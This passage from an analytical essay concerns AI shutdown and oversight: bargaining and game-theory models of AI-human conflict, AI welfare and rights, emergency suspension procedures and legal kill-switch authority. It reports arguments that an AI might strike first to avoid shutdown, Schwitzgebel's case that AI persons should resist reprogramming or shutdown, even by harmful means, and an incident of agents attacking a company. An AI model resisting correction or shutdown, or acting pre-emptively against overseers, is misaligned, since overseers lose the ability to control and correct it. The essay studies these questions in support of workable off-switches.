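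An overseer should likewise have to explain why each milder measure would fail against the particular system. In the hospital example, it could not reject the older version merely because the current one hid its actions. It would need some evidence about the older version, which engineers could probably get within hours by running it on last month's admissions. In an emergency the overseer might have time to write only two sentences, but even these would let a reviewer check later whether it had considered the alternatives. Measures that are harder to undo should require a more thorough explanation, just as they require stronger evidence.

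### Why two rational sides might still fight

Skipping steps may be risky even when an overseer has good reasons to do it, because a capable AI system that could predict that its overseer would move straight to a shutdown might have a reason to act first. Goldstein, in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, analyses this danger with a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states. He applies it to future AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can plan strategically, and have roughly human levels of power. Much weaker systems pose little risk in his view, and the model does not apply to much stronger ones.

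In the bargaining model, war is a costly lottery. Two sides divide a stock of resources, and if they fight, the winner takes whatever the war has not destroyed. Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning and *d* the share of the resources that war destroys. The AI can expect *p*(1 − *d*) from fighting and humanity can expect (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). Both prefer a deal to war if the AI's share is between

*p*(1 − *d*) and 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*).

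If each side has a 50% chance of winning and war would destroy 20% of the resources, each can expect 40% from fighting. Any deal that gives the AI between 40% and 60% is at least as good as war for both. If the two sides agree about the odds, the gap between these limits equals *d*, the share of resources war would destroy, so there is room for a deal whenever war would destroy anything.

The AI and humanity may not reach a deal if they disagree about the AI's chance of winning a conflict. Suppose the AI estimates its chance at 80% while humanity still puts it at 50%. The AI will then demand at least 64% of the resources, and humanity will offer at most 60%. Goldstein expects such disagreements because AI abilities are hard to measure and the two sides have never fought before. He also expects people to be overconfident, since many will assume that an AI system could never disobey. Better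 tests of what AI systems can do would help. An overseer could also make clear that it can stop a system, without revealing how.

The second difficulty is that a deal may not last if one side is becoming stronger. Suppose there are two rounds, each worth 1, and fighting destroys 20% of the value. Humanity has a 90% chance of winning now but only a 10% chance later. If it fights now and wins, it controls the remaining 80% in both rounds, so fighting is worth 2 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.44. Even if the AI offered humanity everything in the first round, the stronger AI would demand at least 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in the second. Humanity would get 1 + 0.28 = 1.28, so it would rather fight now. The AI could foresee this and attack first. Goldstein regards an off-switch as especially difficult to bargain over, because an AI that accepted one would have less power in every later negotiation.

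A third difficulty is that the sides may not know where to stop once a conflict begins. In human wars, both sides often respect obvious limits, such as a coastline or the ban on poison gas, because each expects the other to. Goldstein points out that many of these limits would have no equivalent for AI systems, which may have no territory or civilians of their own. He suggests creating artificial limits, for example by publishing a "price list" that matches each harm an AI might do with a particular response. He takes the idea from the physicist Leo Szilard, who proposed a similar list for nuclear weapons in 1955.

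An overseer's ladder of measures could serve as such a list. But before relying on it, the overseer would need to know whether a system would do better by respecting the list than by acting first.

### Salib and Goldstein's game

Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, model the incentives as a game between humans and AIs in which each can attack or ignore the other. The table lists the AI's payoff first and the humans' second. Only the ranking of the payoffs matters, since their sizes are arbitrary.

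| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| **AI ignores** | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

If humans attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by ignoring them. If humans ignore it, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by ignoring them. Attacking is better for the AI either way, and the same is true for humans. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have gotten 3,000 if they had ignored each other. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

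A human "attack" in this game includes shutting an AI down, retraining it or controlling it completely. Salib and Goldstein assume that each side will try to disable the other permanently, since an opponent that recovers could strike back. The game therefore has no mild steps, which is its greatest weakness as a guide for overseers, who can suspend a system for a day and then restore it. *From Conflict to Coexistence*, an essay on their proposal, also objects that a game with two unified players and two choices each is too simple. Salib and Goldstein anticipate part of this objection by arguing that copies of one system that share a goal and can coordinate may behave like one player.

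The game applies only to what Salib and Goldstein call moderately powerful systems, which could perhaps escape human control but would risk a great deal by trying. They considered the AI systems of early 2026 too weak to qualify, because people could reliably turn them off. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face the month after the article appeared, but people still managed to stop them.

An AI that already expects permanent shutdown has nothing more to lose, so threatening harsher punishment cannot deter it. Salib and Goldstein consider giving AIs a legal right not to be needlessly shut down, deleted or given new goals. Humans could still make the AI work almost entirely for them, but they would have to treat it somewhat better. With this right, in their example, an AI that obeys gets a payoff of 1,500 and the humans who exploit it get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 from a fight, and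 the humans would get only 3,000 from leaving it alone, so neither side has a reason to change course.

Salib and Goldstein doubt that such a right would work in practice. It depends heavily on the payoffs, because it has to transfer more than 1,000 from humans to the AI and still leave humans with more than 3,000, which is possible only if a one-sided attack was worth more than 4,000. The right also isn't credible, because anything that makes the AI better off makes humans worse off, and humans could withdraw the right whenever they chose. They prefer to let AIs own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Trade makes both sides richer, so over time peace could become worth more to each than a successful attack.

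### Whether published limits would reduce the incentive to act first

A published limit on intervention is more modest than a legal right. For example, an overseer might announce that it will preserve the weights of any system it suspends and restart the system if a review clears it. In the game, this would raise the AI's payoff when it holds back and humans intervene. Suppose the payoff rises from 0 to 1,500, the figure for an AI that obeys under Salib and Goldstein's legal right. If the AI thinks there is only a 50% chance that the overseer will keep its word, the promise is worth half as much, 750.

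The effect depends on how much the AI could gain by attacking people who were going to leave it alone. In the prisoner's dilemma, that gain is 5,000, more than the 3,000 it gets from peace. In an assurance game, each side gains more from peace than from a successful attack, so it attacks only if it fears that the other will. The table uses an invented gain of 2,500 for the assurance game and shows when the AI would do better by attacking than by holding back.

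| AI's gain from a one-sided attack | No limits | Limits it half believes | Limits it fully believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 (prisoner's dilemma) | Always | Always | If the chance of intervention is below 80% |
| 2,500 (assurance game) | If the chance is above 33% | If the chance is above 67% | Never |

Published limits work well in the assurance game. Without them, a one-in-three chance of human intervention is enough to make an attack worthwhile for the AI. If the AI fully believes the limits, attacking isn't worthwhile however likely it thinks intervention is. The limits help much less in the prisoner's dilemma, where they restrain only an AI that is almost sure humans will intervene. An AI that expects to be left alone could still gain 5,000 from a surprise attack. Salib and Goldstein notice the same oddity in their own example, where humans are safe only as long as they keep exploiting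 the AI.

Researchers disagree about which game better describes the situation. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) allows for both. If the AI would gain by confronting people who trust it, conflict is the only stable outcome. If it would lose, peace is also stable, but an expectation of imminent attack makes conflict more likely. *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) discusses the assurance game as a model of cooperation but argues that current AI development does not meet its conditions, because even developers cannot tell what their systems value, and the systems have no reason to trust people and no remedy if people break a promise.

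An overseer can influence which game it is in by improving security, which reduces what a system could gain from an attack. Gruetzemacher argues that resilient infrastructure would deter a hostile system by making its plans less certain to succeed. In the table, better security moves the overseer from the upper row to the lower one, where its promises have more effect. Published limits are therefore useful alongside security, but they are a poor substitute for it.

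The promises must also be both valuable to the system and believable, and these requirements conflict. Preserving weights costs an overseer little, so the promise is easy to believe, but a stored system achieves none of its goals. Salib and Goldstein make a similar point about a company that is forbidden to delete a model and instead gives nearly all its computers to a successor. A promise of continued computing power would be worth more to the system, but people would have a stronger reason to break it. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes to solve this by giving AI systems irrevocable ownership of their weights and computing resources. That would make the promise more credible, but it would also prevent the overseer from seizing either one from a dangerous system. A promise to restart a system that passes a review is a better compromise, because the company wants its product back and so has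 its own reason to keep the promise.

This analysis assumes that the AI compares payoffs as the players in the game do, and nobody has shown that any current model does so reliably. The percentages in the table also depend on invented payoffs. But the limits would take few resources to adopt, and most of them would protect users and developers even if they had no effect on the AI.

An overseer can accept such limits and still skip steps if it is careful about what it promises. It should not promise to begin with a warning or to try every mild measure first, because it may have to break that promise in an emergency. It can promise that even a sudden suspension will preserve the weights, that a review will follow, and that the system can return if it passes the review.

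## What the AI system itself may be owed

A promise to preserve a system's weights may make it less likely to resist a shutdown, whether or not the system has interests. If the system is a moral patient, the overseer may also owe it some protection for its own sake. The overseer would still have the right to stop it, as police may stop a dangerous person. But the overseer would have to weigh harm to the system as well as harm to users, and would need a stronger reason to do anything irreversible.

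### Which measures could harm a system

Whether a measure harms an AI system depends on what the system is. Alexander and Simon point out that each running instance of a language model can take on a range of personas. The being with interests, if there is one, could be the model, one running instance, or a persona that many instances share.

The measures also differ in what they preserve. A pause stops the running copies and saves the weights and each copy's current state, such as its record of an unfinished task. A suspension that keeps only the weights loses that state. Retraining changes the weights.

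| Measure | If the being is the model | If it is one running instance | If it is a shared persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, with weights and state saved | It survives | It survives | It survives |
| Suspension, with only the weights kept | It survives | It ends | It survives |
| Retraining | It survives small changes, perhaps not large ones | It ends if the new weights replace the old | It may end if its values change |
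| Deletion of every copy | It ends | It ends | It ends, unless another model can reproduce it |

Only the pause preserves the being on all three views, and it is often easy to arrange for a language model. The state of a conversation is mostly the text so far, so engineers can save the text and later feed it back to the same weights. Alexander and Simon think it will be easier to say what the being is for some robots, such as one that does all its thinking on its own hardware and holds memories that nobody can back up.

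An AI system can survive a pause and still be worse off. A paused system can permanently lose opportunities, though Alexander and Simon compare a pause to dreamless sleep and claim that the system gives up none. For example, if a system wants to help a patient recover and the patient dies during the pause, the system can never fulfill that desire. On theories that count frustrated desires as harm, the pause has harmed the system, though much less than deletion would have.

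Retraining is harder to rank. Engineers usually regard it as a repair, milder than a shutdown, because customers get a working product back. For a being with values of its own, it might be worse than storage. Most people would probably rather spend a year unconscious than wake up with values someone else chose. An overseer can reduce this problem by saving the old weights before retraining the model.

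### Wrongful destruction and the plea of self-defence

*AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a fictional company that builds Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, in 2080. The engineers combine brain scans from thousands of volunteers, and for a long time the result thinks no more coherently than someone dreaming or psychotic. They test Emma in simulated worlds, erase her memories when she makes choices they dislike, and routinely delete whole copies of her. Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs her, including wrongful destruction.

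Bradley and Saad argue that destroying a person is normally a grave wrong unless something excuses it, such as self-defence when there is no other way to survive. The company cannot use that excuse for the early copies, which were too confused to threaten anyone. The later, coherent copies pose no immediate threat either. Bradley and Saad compare deleting them to assassinating innocent scientists because their skills could cause a catastrophe if misused. The company can hardly plead self-defence even if, as it might answer, an untested Emma is much more dangerous than any scientist, because it made her knowing the risk.

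This last step is convincing when a creator is protecting only itself. Suppose a man secretly gives a stranger a drug that he knows will make the stranger violent, and the stranger attacks him. The man should run away or accept some injuries before he kills someone he put in that condition.

Now suppose they are in a railway carriage and the stranger attacks the other passengers. The passengers did not drug him, so they keep their right to protection. The man who drugged him may restrain him on their behalf, just as the owner of a dangerous dog may pull it off a child. Many philosophers would permit the passengers to kill the stranger if nothing less would save their lives, although Otsuka's view of innocent threats would forbid it.

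The public's right to protection lets a developer stop a dangerous system, but it justifies only what the public needs. If suspending the system would keep people safe, that right gives the developer no reason to delete it. The developer also should not count its own losses against the system, so it should pay for secure storage even if deletion would be cheaper. A government that funded or licensed the project shares some of the responsibility, but most of its citizens are still bystanders.

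The bystanders' right also does not justify creating the next dangerous system. If a company repeatedly made beings like Emma and destroyed the ones that turned out badly, it could defend each emergency shutdown but not the overall practice. Bradley and Saad's argument is mostly about such routine destruction during development, so the reply about bystanders does not address most of it.

A creator might instead argue that destroying the being is the lesser evil. Bradley and Saad answer that such claims deserve scepticism, because people have often excused atrocities against outsiders by appealing to a greater good. They are right to demand strong evidence, but scepticism is not a reason to reject the claim once the evidence is strong, for example when a system has already begun to kill people and its overseers cannot suspend it.

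### Safety measures that would wrong a person

Many measures that make AI systems safer would be wrong if used on people. In *Is there a tension between AI safety and AI welfare?* (2025), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and Toni Sims discuss constraint, deception, surveillance, alteration, suffering, death and disenfranchisement. They conclude that the tension between protecting people and protecting AI systems is moderately strong, and they recommend looking for measures that protect both. *AI Welfare*, MINT Research's review of the recent literature, calls the identification of this tension its sharpest conceptual contribution. *AI Welfare Risks*, a summary of a paper accepted by *Philosophical Studies*, similarly argues that behavioural restrictions and reinforcement learning (training a model through rewards and penalties) could harm near-future systems.

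Others think AI welfare and AI safety conflict less than they seem to. *Understand, align, cooperate* acknowledges real tensions but argues that many of the best ways to protect AI systems would also protect humans. *How do AI welfare and AI safety interact*, a forum post, cites the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that an AI takeover could be even worse for AI systems' welfare than human control. A system that seized power might not treat other systems well.

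Some interventions conflict with a system's possible interests much more than others. A pause protects people while it lasts and does the system little harm. Retraining is difficult to reconcile with a system's interests, because the overseer wants to change the system's goals and the system, if it has interests, may want to keep them. Deceptive tests raise a similar problem, because an overseer often learns most about a system when it cannot tell that it is being tested, but the system cannot give informed consent to being deceived.

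Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, objects to the apparently easy solution of designing systems that want to serve people and do not mind being switched off. He discusses Klara, the robot narrator of a Kazuo Ishiguro novel. She has humanlike intelligence and emotions and wants nothing more than to serve the child who owns her. Schwitzgebel thinks making such a being would be an atrocity even if it were happy, because its makers would have given it too little self-respect to see itself as anyone's equal.

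He calls a system "safe" if people can rely on it never to act against human interests, and "aligned" if its goals match human goals. He argues that any AI with humanlike moral standing should be able to reject its designers' values and rebel against oppression, so no such AI should be safe and aligned in these senses. It should be inclined to resist when people try to reprogram it or shut it down, and it may use harmful means "if the situation warrants". He adds that developers who want safe and aligned systems should build ones they know lack humanlike moral standing.

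Schwitzgebel defines safety in a very demanding way. He says a soldier who dies to save a child's life may be admirable, and contrasts him with one who dies to spare a friend a 5% risk of death. He thinks a fully safe and aligned AI would have to make the second sacrifice too. Accepting a shutdown requires far less. Someone exposed to Ebola can accept quarantine without lacking self-respect, and an AI could accept a short suspension with a fair review in the same way. Schwitzgebel's argument is stronger against a system that would welcome its own deletion for a customer's convenience.

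He also allows exceptions, such as creating one safe and aligned AI person if that were the only way to save humanity. An overseer who faces a dangerous system that already exists needs an off-switch that works without the system's agreement, because even a system with good values might resist a shutdown that it judged to be unjust. A right to resist, if the system had one, would not make the shutdown wrong. Thomas Hobbes similarly thought that a condemned man may resist his execution even when the sovereign has every right to carry it out.

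### A right to continued existence and an off-switch

Alexander and Simon's "AI Rights with an Off-Switch", published in October 2026, is the most detailed attempt to show how a government could respect an AI person and still shut it down. They write mainly about American law and hypothetical future systems, and they do not recommend building any. They focus on AIs that would be natural persons, whose rights the state recognises but does not create. An AI with only a corporation's rights would raise no new problem, because the state creates corporations and can dissolve them.

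Alexander and Simon suggest six possible criteria for recognising an AI system as a natural person:

- reasoning
- autonomy
- an identity that persists over time
- sentience or consciousness
- a robust inclination to act morally
- the ability to make and keep promises

They leave it to lawmakers to decide which of these are necessary. Systems that nobody could align would probably not qualify, so the proposed rights would not prevent anyone from switching them off. This makes the proposal safer, but it may also leave the systems that overseers have most reason to stop without protection under it. The difficult case would be a system that qualified and later became dangerous.

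The main right in their proposal is "continuity of existence", which resembles the human right to life. It would include rights to maintain a persistent state, not to be permanently deleted, and to have a single, unified identity. They mention a right to the energy an AI person needs but do not endorse it. They argue that a suspension preserving both weights and state violates none of these rights. It restricts only the system's liberty, which governments may restrict for public safety, as they do with quarantine and pre-trial detention.

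The balancing is then fairly simple. If suspending the system would protect people, their rights to life and security outweigh its liberty. A government that wanted to delete the system would be weighing one being's existence against others' lives, and would have to show that suspension was not enough. Alexander and Simon doubt that a merely predicted danger would justify deletion. They think the law would allow suspension in almost every case relevant to safety, and that suspension might well be adequate.

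One proposal uses the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide how much procedure an AI person should receive. The U.S. Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits before he had a full hearing. It weighed three things: how much he stood to lose, how much added safeguards would reduce the risk of a mistake, and what the government needed. The Court noted that he could recover the missed payments if he won later. A system suspended by mistake could likewise return to work, so by this reasoning an overseer needs less procedure before suspending a system than before deleting it.

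| Stage | What happens | What protects the system |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | A monitoring AI finds signs of danger, or the system reports itself | Public rules about which signs count |
| Emergency quarantine | The monitor suspends the system at once | The suspension is temporary, and the weights and state survive |
| Hearing | A board of humans and AI persons restores the system or keeps it inactive | A representative, access to the evidence, a reasoned decision and an appeal |
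| Continued suspension | The board reviews the case at set intervals | The government may have to justify each extension |
| Trial, if the system has done serious harm | A court decides on guilt and punishment | A heavier burden of proof, and death-penalty standards for deletion |

An emergency quarantine does not require a prior hearing. At that point, the system is protected by the published rules and the prompt review that follows. Each AI person would name a representative in advance, because it would be inactive during that review, and the board would appoint one for any system that had not. At later reviews, the government might have to show that no new technique could make the system safe without damaging its autonomy. Treatment could include compulsory retraining, which Alexander and Simon expect to be controversial and want courts to examine with the greatest care.

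The proposal acknowledges that a suspension with no end would amount to deletion. In practice, it could most easily fail by letting suspensions continue indefinitely, because a board would risk little by keeping a frightening system in storage for another year and a great deal by releasing it too soon. The duty to justify each extension would help only if someone outside the board could overturn its decision.

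The monitoring AI, which would not itself be a person, is another weak point. Alexander and Simon would give it powers like those of the police. Because dangerous systems are probably rare, many of the systems it suspended would be harmless. Alexander and Simon call the use of predictions about which systems are dangerous perhaps the most controversial part of their plan. They cite American precedents, including laws that keep some sex offenders confined after their sentences because of what they might do. Courts have allowed such confinement, but that does not show that the predictions are accurate enough. The plan is more defensible for AI than for people because a wrongly paused system loses less than a wrongly confined person.

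### The case against counting a system's interests

Sceptics deny that an AI has any interests to weigh. In *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026) imagine that power will run out within 24 hours and only a single plug is available. It can run either an AI that claims to be conscious and afraid of death or the incubator of a premature baby, who cannot say anything. They argue that unplugging the AI is right and harms nobody.

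Arguments for machine consciousness usually assume that a system with the right computations would be conscious whatever it was made of. Bekkers and Ciaunica reply that this is a debatable philosophical hypothesis, and that nobody who starts from lifeless matter has explained how experience arises from it. They propose Biological Idealism, the view that experience is a basic feature of reality and that only a living body that maintains itself can be a conscious subject. An AI system fails this condition however well it imitates fear, whereas a baby meets it even in dreamless sleep.

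Their example does not depend on their theory. Someone who thought the AI was conscious could also choose to unplug it, because its owners could save its weights and state and restart it later, whereas the baby would die. The theory is also far from established. Bekkers and Ciaunica accept that observations alone cannot settle which view of reality is correct, and they defend theirs as more coherent and economical. In a 2020 survey that Bradley and Saad cite, about 50% of philosophers of mind accepted or leaned towards the view that some future AI systems would be conscious, and about 22% rejected it or leaned against it.

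The sceptics are more convincing about what a plea for survival shows. Language models learn from human writing, much of it by or about people who do not want to die, so a model can produce a moving plea whether or not it feels anything. An overseer should therefore not treat a plea as evidence of suffering unless something other than the text supports it. Bekkers and Ciaunica also warn that concern for machines could use up attention and energy that living beings need.

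Another group worries more about what would happen if people believed AI systems had interests than about whether they do. Alexander and Simon name the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman and the physicist Max Tegmark among the prominent people who fear that rights for AI would make an off-switch harder to justify. The fear is reasonable. An engineer might hesitate for an hour because a system was begging not to be shut down, or a lawyer might persuade a judge to block a shutdown while experts argued about consciousness. During an attack, people could die because of either delay.

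Legal protection could also encourage AI systems to imitate consciousness. Bradley and Saad, who favour some protections, warn that AI systems without any interests might acquire the outward signs of consciousness because those signs would help them achieve their goals. If a claim of suffering could delay a shutdown, a system trying to avoid shutdown would have a reason to make that claim.

Alexander and Simon reply that a rights regime would add paperwork but no serious legal obstacle, and that a system with rights might be more willing to cooperate. Their emergency procedure answers much of the objection about delay, since the suspension comes before any argument. The claim about cooperation depends on how future systems behave, which nobody can yet test. Whatever lawmakers decide about rights, they could adopt a simple rule now. A claim about a system's welfare should never delay a suspension,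 but an overseer should have to consider it before deleting the system.

MINT Research notes that some American states have moved to ban AI personhood. Such a law can stop a system from suing, but it does not determine whether the system suffers, and it need not prevent a developer from taking precautions.

### Keeping the weights when nobody knows

Bradley and Saad argue that the treatment of Emma, an emulation of a human brain, would need to be justified even if there were only a 1% chance that she had interests comparable to a human's. They point out that nobody would let an airline impose that level of risk on its passengers. Today's language models resemble brains much less than Emma does. For near-term systems, Bradley and Saad rely on features that scientific theories associate with consciousness, such as a "global workspace" that broadcasts information to a system's many specialised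 parts. They conclude that some such systems will deserve moral consideration, though they don't claim to know that these systems will be conscious.

An overseer does not need to settle how likely an AI system is to have interests before taking cheap precautions, such as storing its weights after a shutdown. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each has two terabytes of weights, which cost about $40 a month to store at two cents per gigabyte. Protecting them from theft costs considerably more, but a developer has to do that anyway while it uses the model. Even a small chance of avoiding a serious wrong is worth this expense. Keeping a dangerous system running for its own sake would be different, because it would endanger people, who certainly have interests, to protect a system that may have none.

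The argument needs a limit, because anyone can make the possible suffering of AI systems look enormous by imagining billions of copies. An overseer could take the system's possible interests into account when choosing between measures that protect people about equally well. It could also pay for modest precautions, such as saving an agent's logs as well as its weights when suspending it, keeping a copy of the original weights before retraining a model, and delaying deletion until someone has reviewed the case.

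Anthropic adopted a policy of this kind in November 2025. Alexander and Simon report that it committed to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of all models it releases publicly or uses significantly inside the company. One reason it gave was the models' possible welfare. Anthropic also committed to interview models before retiring them and to record their preferences, though it did not promise to act on them.

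The policy shows that a leading developer considers such storage affordable, but it protects only some of the beings that might have interests. It does not cover the many experimental versions made and discarded during training, which are the closest equivalents of the early copies of Emma. Keeping the weights also does not preserve the state of each running copy, so the policy would help little if the beings that matter are instances. Bradley and Saad add that each backup may create another being that someone could later wrongly destroy, and that a company would need some principle for deciding when to make backups.

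A promise to preserve weights may also have to be broken if thieves are about to steal them, even if the system is a moral patient. Anthropic's pledge would not bind a government that seized the weights, or a creditor that acquired them in a bankruptcy, unless a law or contract required them to honor it.

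## Who may give the order, how it is reviewed and how it ends

Rules about preserving weights and reviewing suspensions work only if the person who gives the order cannot ignore them. The power to order a stop could belong to the developer, a regulator, a court, a head of government or an international body. None of them is well informed, fast and independent all at once.

| Who gives the order | Knowledge of the system | Speed | Conflict of interest | Main risk of abuse |
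|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Best for its own models, poor for others' | Minutes | It loses revenue by stopping | Hiding a fault or stopping too late |
| Regulator | Mostly what developers report | Hours to weeks | It may want to please politicians or the industry | Treating some companies more harshly than others |
| Court | Mostly what the parties present | Hours at best, often months | Usually little | Companies may use lawsuits to delay a stop |
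| Head of government | Intelligence reports, little technical detail | Hours | Elections, allies and the economy | Punishing critics or protecting friends |
| International body | What member states share | Probably weeks | Rivalry between members | Members may block a stop or seek one to gain an advantage |

The developer should always be able to stop its own model, because nobody else can act within minutes. But the developer has a financial reason to wait, and it cannot stop anyone else's model. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, in which the campaign group ControlAI argues for shutdown powers, points out that a company that noticed a serious problem in another company's system might need hours or days to reach the right people and persuade them to act.

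A regulator loses no revenue when a model stops, but it depends on developers for information. Perez notes that aviation and rail regulators depend on companies in the same way, but those regulators can use mandatory incident reports and independent investigators to check what companies tell them. AI regulators don't have anything comparable yet.

Courts are better suited to reviewing emergency stops than to ordering them. They can act quickly when someone brings them a clear case. In 2010 an American court let Microsoft cut off the web addresses that controlled Waledac, a network of hijacked computers, before the network's operators could respond. But a court has to wait for someone to ask, and in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court held that anyone seeking a preliminary injunction must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. A 2.5%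 chance of a $10 billion loss, which was enough to justify a suspension in the earlier example, would fail that test.

A head of government can coordinate several agencies and has access to secret intelligence, but also has the most political reasons to misuse the power, including by refusing to stop a dangerous model. According to the Associated Press's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), President Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the AI industry, which he sees as driving the stock market. A regulator who needed his permission to stop a model might not get it in time.

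ControlAI also suggests infrastructure for an international kill switch. An international body would have the best claim to act for everyone a system endangers, but governments seldom give such bodies the power to act alone. The International Atomic Energy Agency's board, made up of member states, can report a country to the UN Security Council, but the agency cannot shut down that country's reactors.

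The power to stop an AI system should be divided. The developer should be required to stop its own model at once, and one named regulator should be able to order a temporary stop if the developer does not. A court should review that order soon afterwards and have to approve any deletion or permanent shutdown in advance. Only a head of government should be able to order measures that disrupt national infrastructure or affect another country.

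It matters that the law names one regulator. In South Korea the head of any central government agency may require an emergency shutdown, and Perez doubts that a power spread across so many agencies would work in an emergency. An American executive order of June 2026 gave AI security tasks to five senior officials and put none of them in charge. When the government used export controls to stop an AI product that month, it involved none of the five.

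### Who stops AI systems in practice

Perez's incident study found no stop in about 80% of 1,213 cases and recorded who or what stopped the system in the other 241. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases. Government agencies ordered a stop in 58 and courts in 41, so public authorities were responsible for about two in five stops. Platforms or cloud providers cut the system off in 34 cases, and an automatic mechanism inside the system stopped it in 32.

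The cases come from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms. Perez set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his questions. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex then coded the remaining 1,400 independently, and he dropped 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm. The models recorded what stopped the system and, if nothing did, whether a stop had been available, possible but absent, or impossible. They did not classify a stop as impossible in any of the cases.

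In 632 cases, the system could have had a stop but did not. What was missing depended heavily on the type of harm and on how independently the system acted.

| Type of case | Missing legal authority | Missing technology | Legal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Non-agentic system | 467 | 71 | 87% |
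| System that assists a person | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Agentic system | 5 | 30 | 14% |

The first four rows and the last three divide the same 632 cases in different ways.

The figures are less reliable than they look. The two models agreed on what stopped the system in 80% of cases, but they agreed on whether a stop was feasible in only 60%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when coders always agree, was 0.46 for the first question and 0.32 for the second. Perez settled disagreements by rules he fixed in advance, and decided the agentic and physical cases himself. He also checked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed his coding of five. He has no measure of agreement on whether the missing element was legal or technical. He also counts harmful content on platforms as a legal gap, which raises the legal share.

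The 80% figure probably overstates how often harmful AI goes unstopped, because an engineer who halts a system before it hurts anyone seldom creates a public incident. Perez also does not count a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete, so the case of a shopping mall that took its security robots out of service within days of one hitting a child counts as one without a stop. Only two of the 1,213 cases involved a system that resisted interruption: a driverless taxi that pulled away from a police officer and a chatbot that kept returning to a political topic after its operators tried to correct it. The study is therefore weak evidence about the systems that most worry lawmakers.

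In 340 of the 972 cases without a stop, somebody could have stopped the system but did not. Perez emphasises this finding less than others, but it may be the most useful one for designing authority. A new legal power would not have helped in those cases unless it came with a duty to use it, or at least to explain not using it, as American law requires of bank regulators.

### What the law already requires

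Perez also surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies and found binding stopping requirements in seven: the EU AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, two sets of Chinese measures, two Korean statutes and Vietnam's AI law. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean statutes and the Vietnamese law provide for stopping a running system. The other four apply to a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence if the customer disables the labelling of AI-generated content. No instrument in force covers the processors, the power supply or the servers that run an agent.

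The count leaves out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving. California's motor vehicle department used such a law in 2023 to suspend Cruise's driverless-taxi permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian. Officials therefore have more power over AI in regulated industries than the survey suggests, but little over a general-purpose agent that belongs to no particular industry.

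The EU's powers are the most extensive of these, but they are divided among several bodies. The provider of a high-risk system must build in a way to stop it, which staff at the business using the system may use but public authorities may not. National authorities can instead require companies to correct, withdraw or recall a system, normally by a deadline of at most 15 working days. The European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing to restrict or withdraw the model.

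Fifteen working days would be reasonable for a biased recruitment tool but too long for an agent that is attacking a hospital. The Act also requires the companies involved to notify one another and the authorities, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped running, so a regulator could receive every required notice while copies continued to operate.

### The AI Kill Switch Act's procedure

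The U.S. House of Representatives bill would give authority to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

| When | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before an order | The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and determines that an incident has occurred |
| As soon as practicable after it | The company preserves the model's weights and operating records, notifies users and operators where it can, and confirms that it has carried out the order |
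| After confirmation | The department verifies compliance through an audit, operating data, an inspection or other forensic review |
| Within 48 hours of the order | The company may ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force |
| Within five days of that petition | The Secretary decides |
| Within 60 days of the order | The company may ask a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review it |

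The Secretary must consult the other two officials but does not need their agreement. Consultation might still reveal a mistake, for example if intelligence officials know that the suspicious traffic came from an ally's exercise.

The audit is one of the bill's best features. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo company Everalbum to delete face-recognition models it had built from users' pictures without proper consent. Perez points out that the agency relied on the company's own sworn statement that it had deleted them, and that outsiders can hardly confirm that no copy survives. An audit could at least check server records. It could also catch a company that followed the wording of an order but not its purpose. For example, after a court ordered Apple to let app developers link to outside payment pages, Apple permitted the links but charged a commission on purchases made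 through them, and the court held it in contempt.

The internal appeal is much weaker, because the Secretary reviews the Secretary's own decision. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the bill treats the silence as "a determination in the negative", which most naturally means the petition fails. The Secretary can therefore defeat a petition by ignoring it. Only the appeals court is independent, and the bill gives it no deadline. The court could probably suspend the order while it considered the case, but the bill does not specify when it should.

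Some deadlines are missing or too long. The Secretary must report each order to Congress, but the bill does not say how soon. A company has 15 days to report an incident, so in an emergency the Secretary might learn of it too late to issue a useful order.

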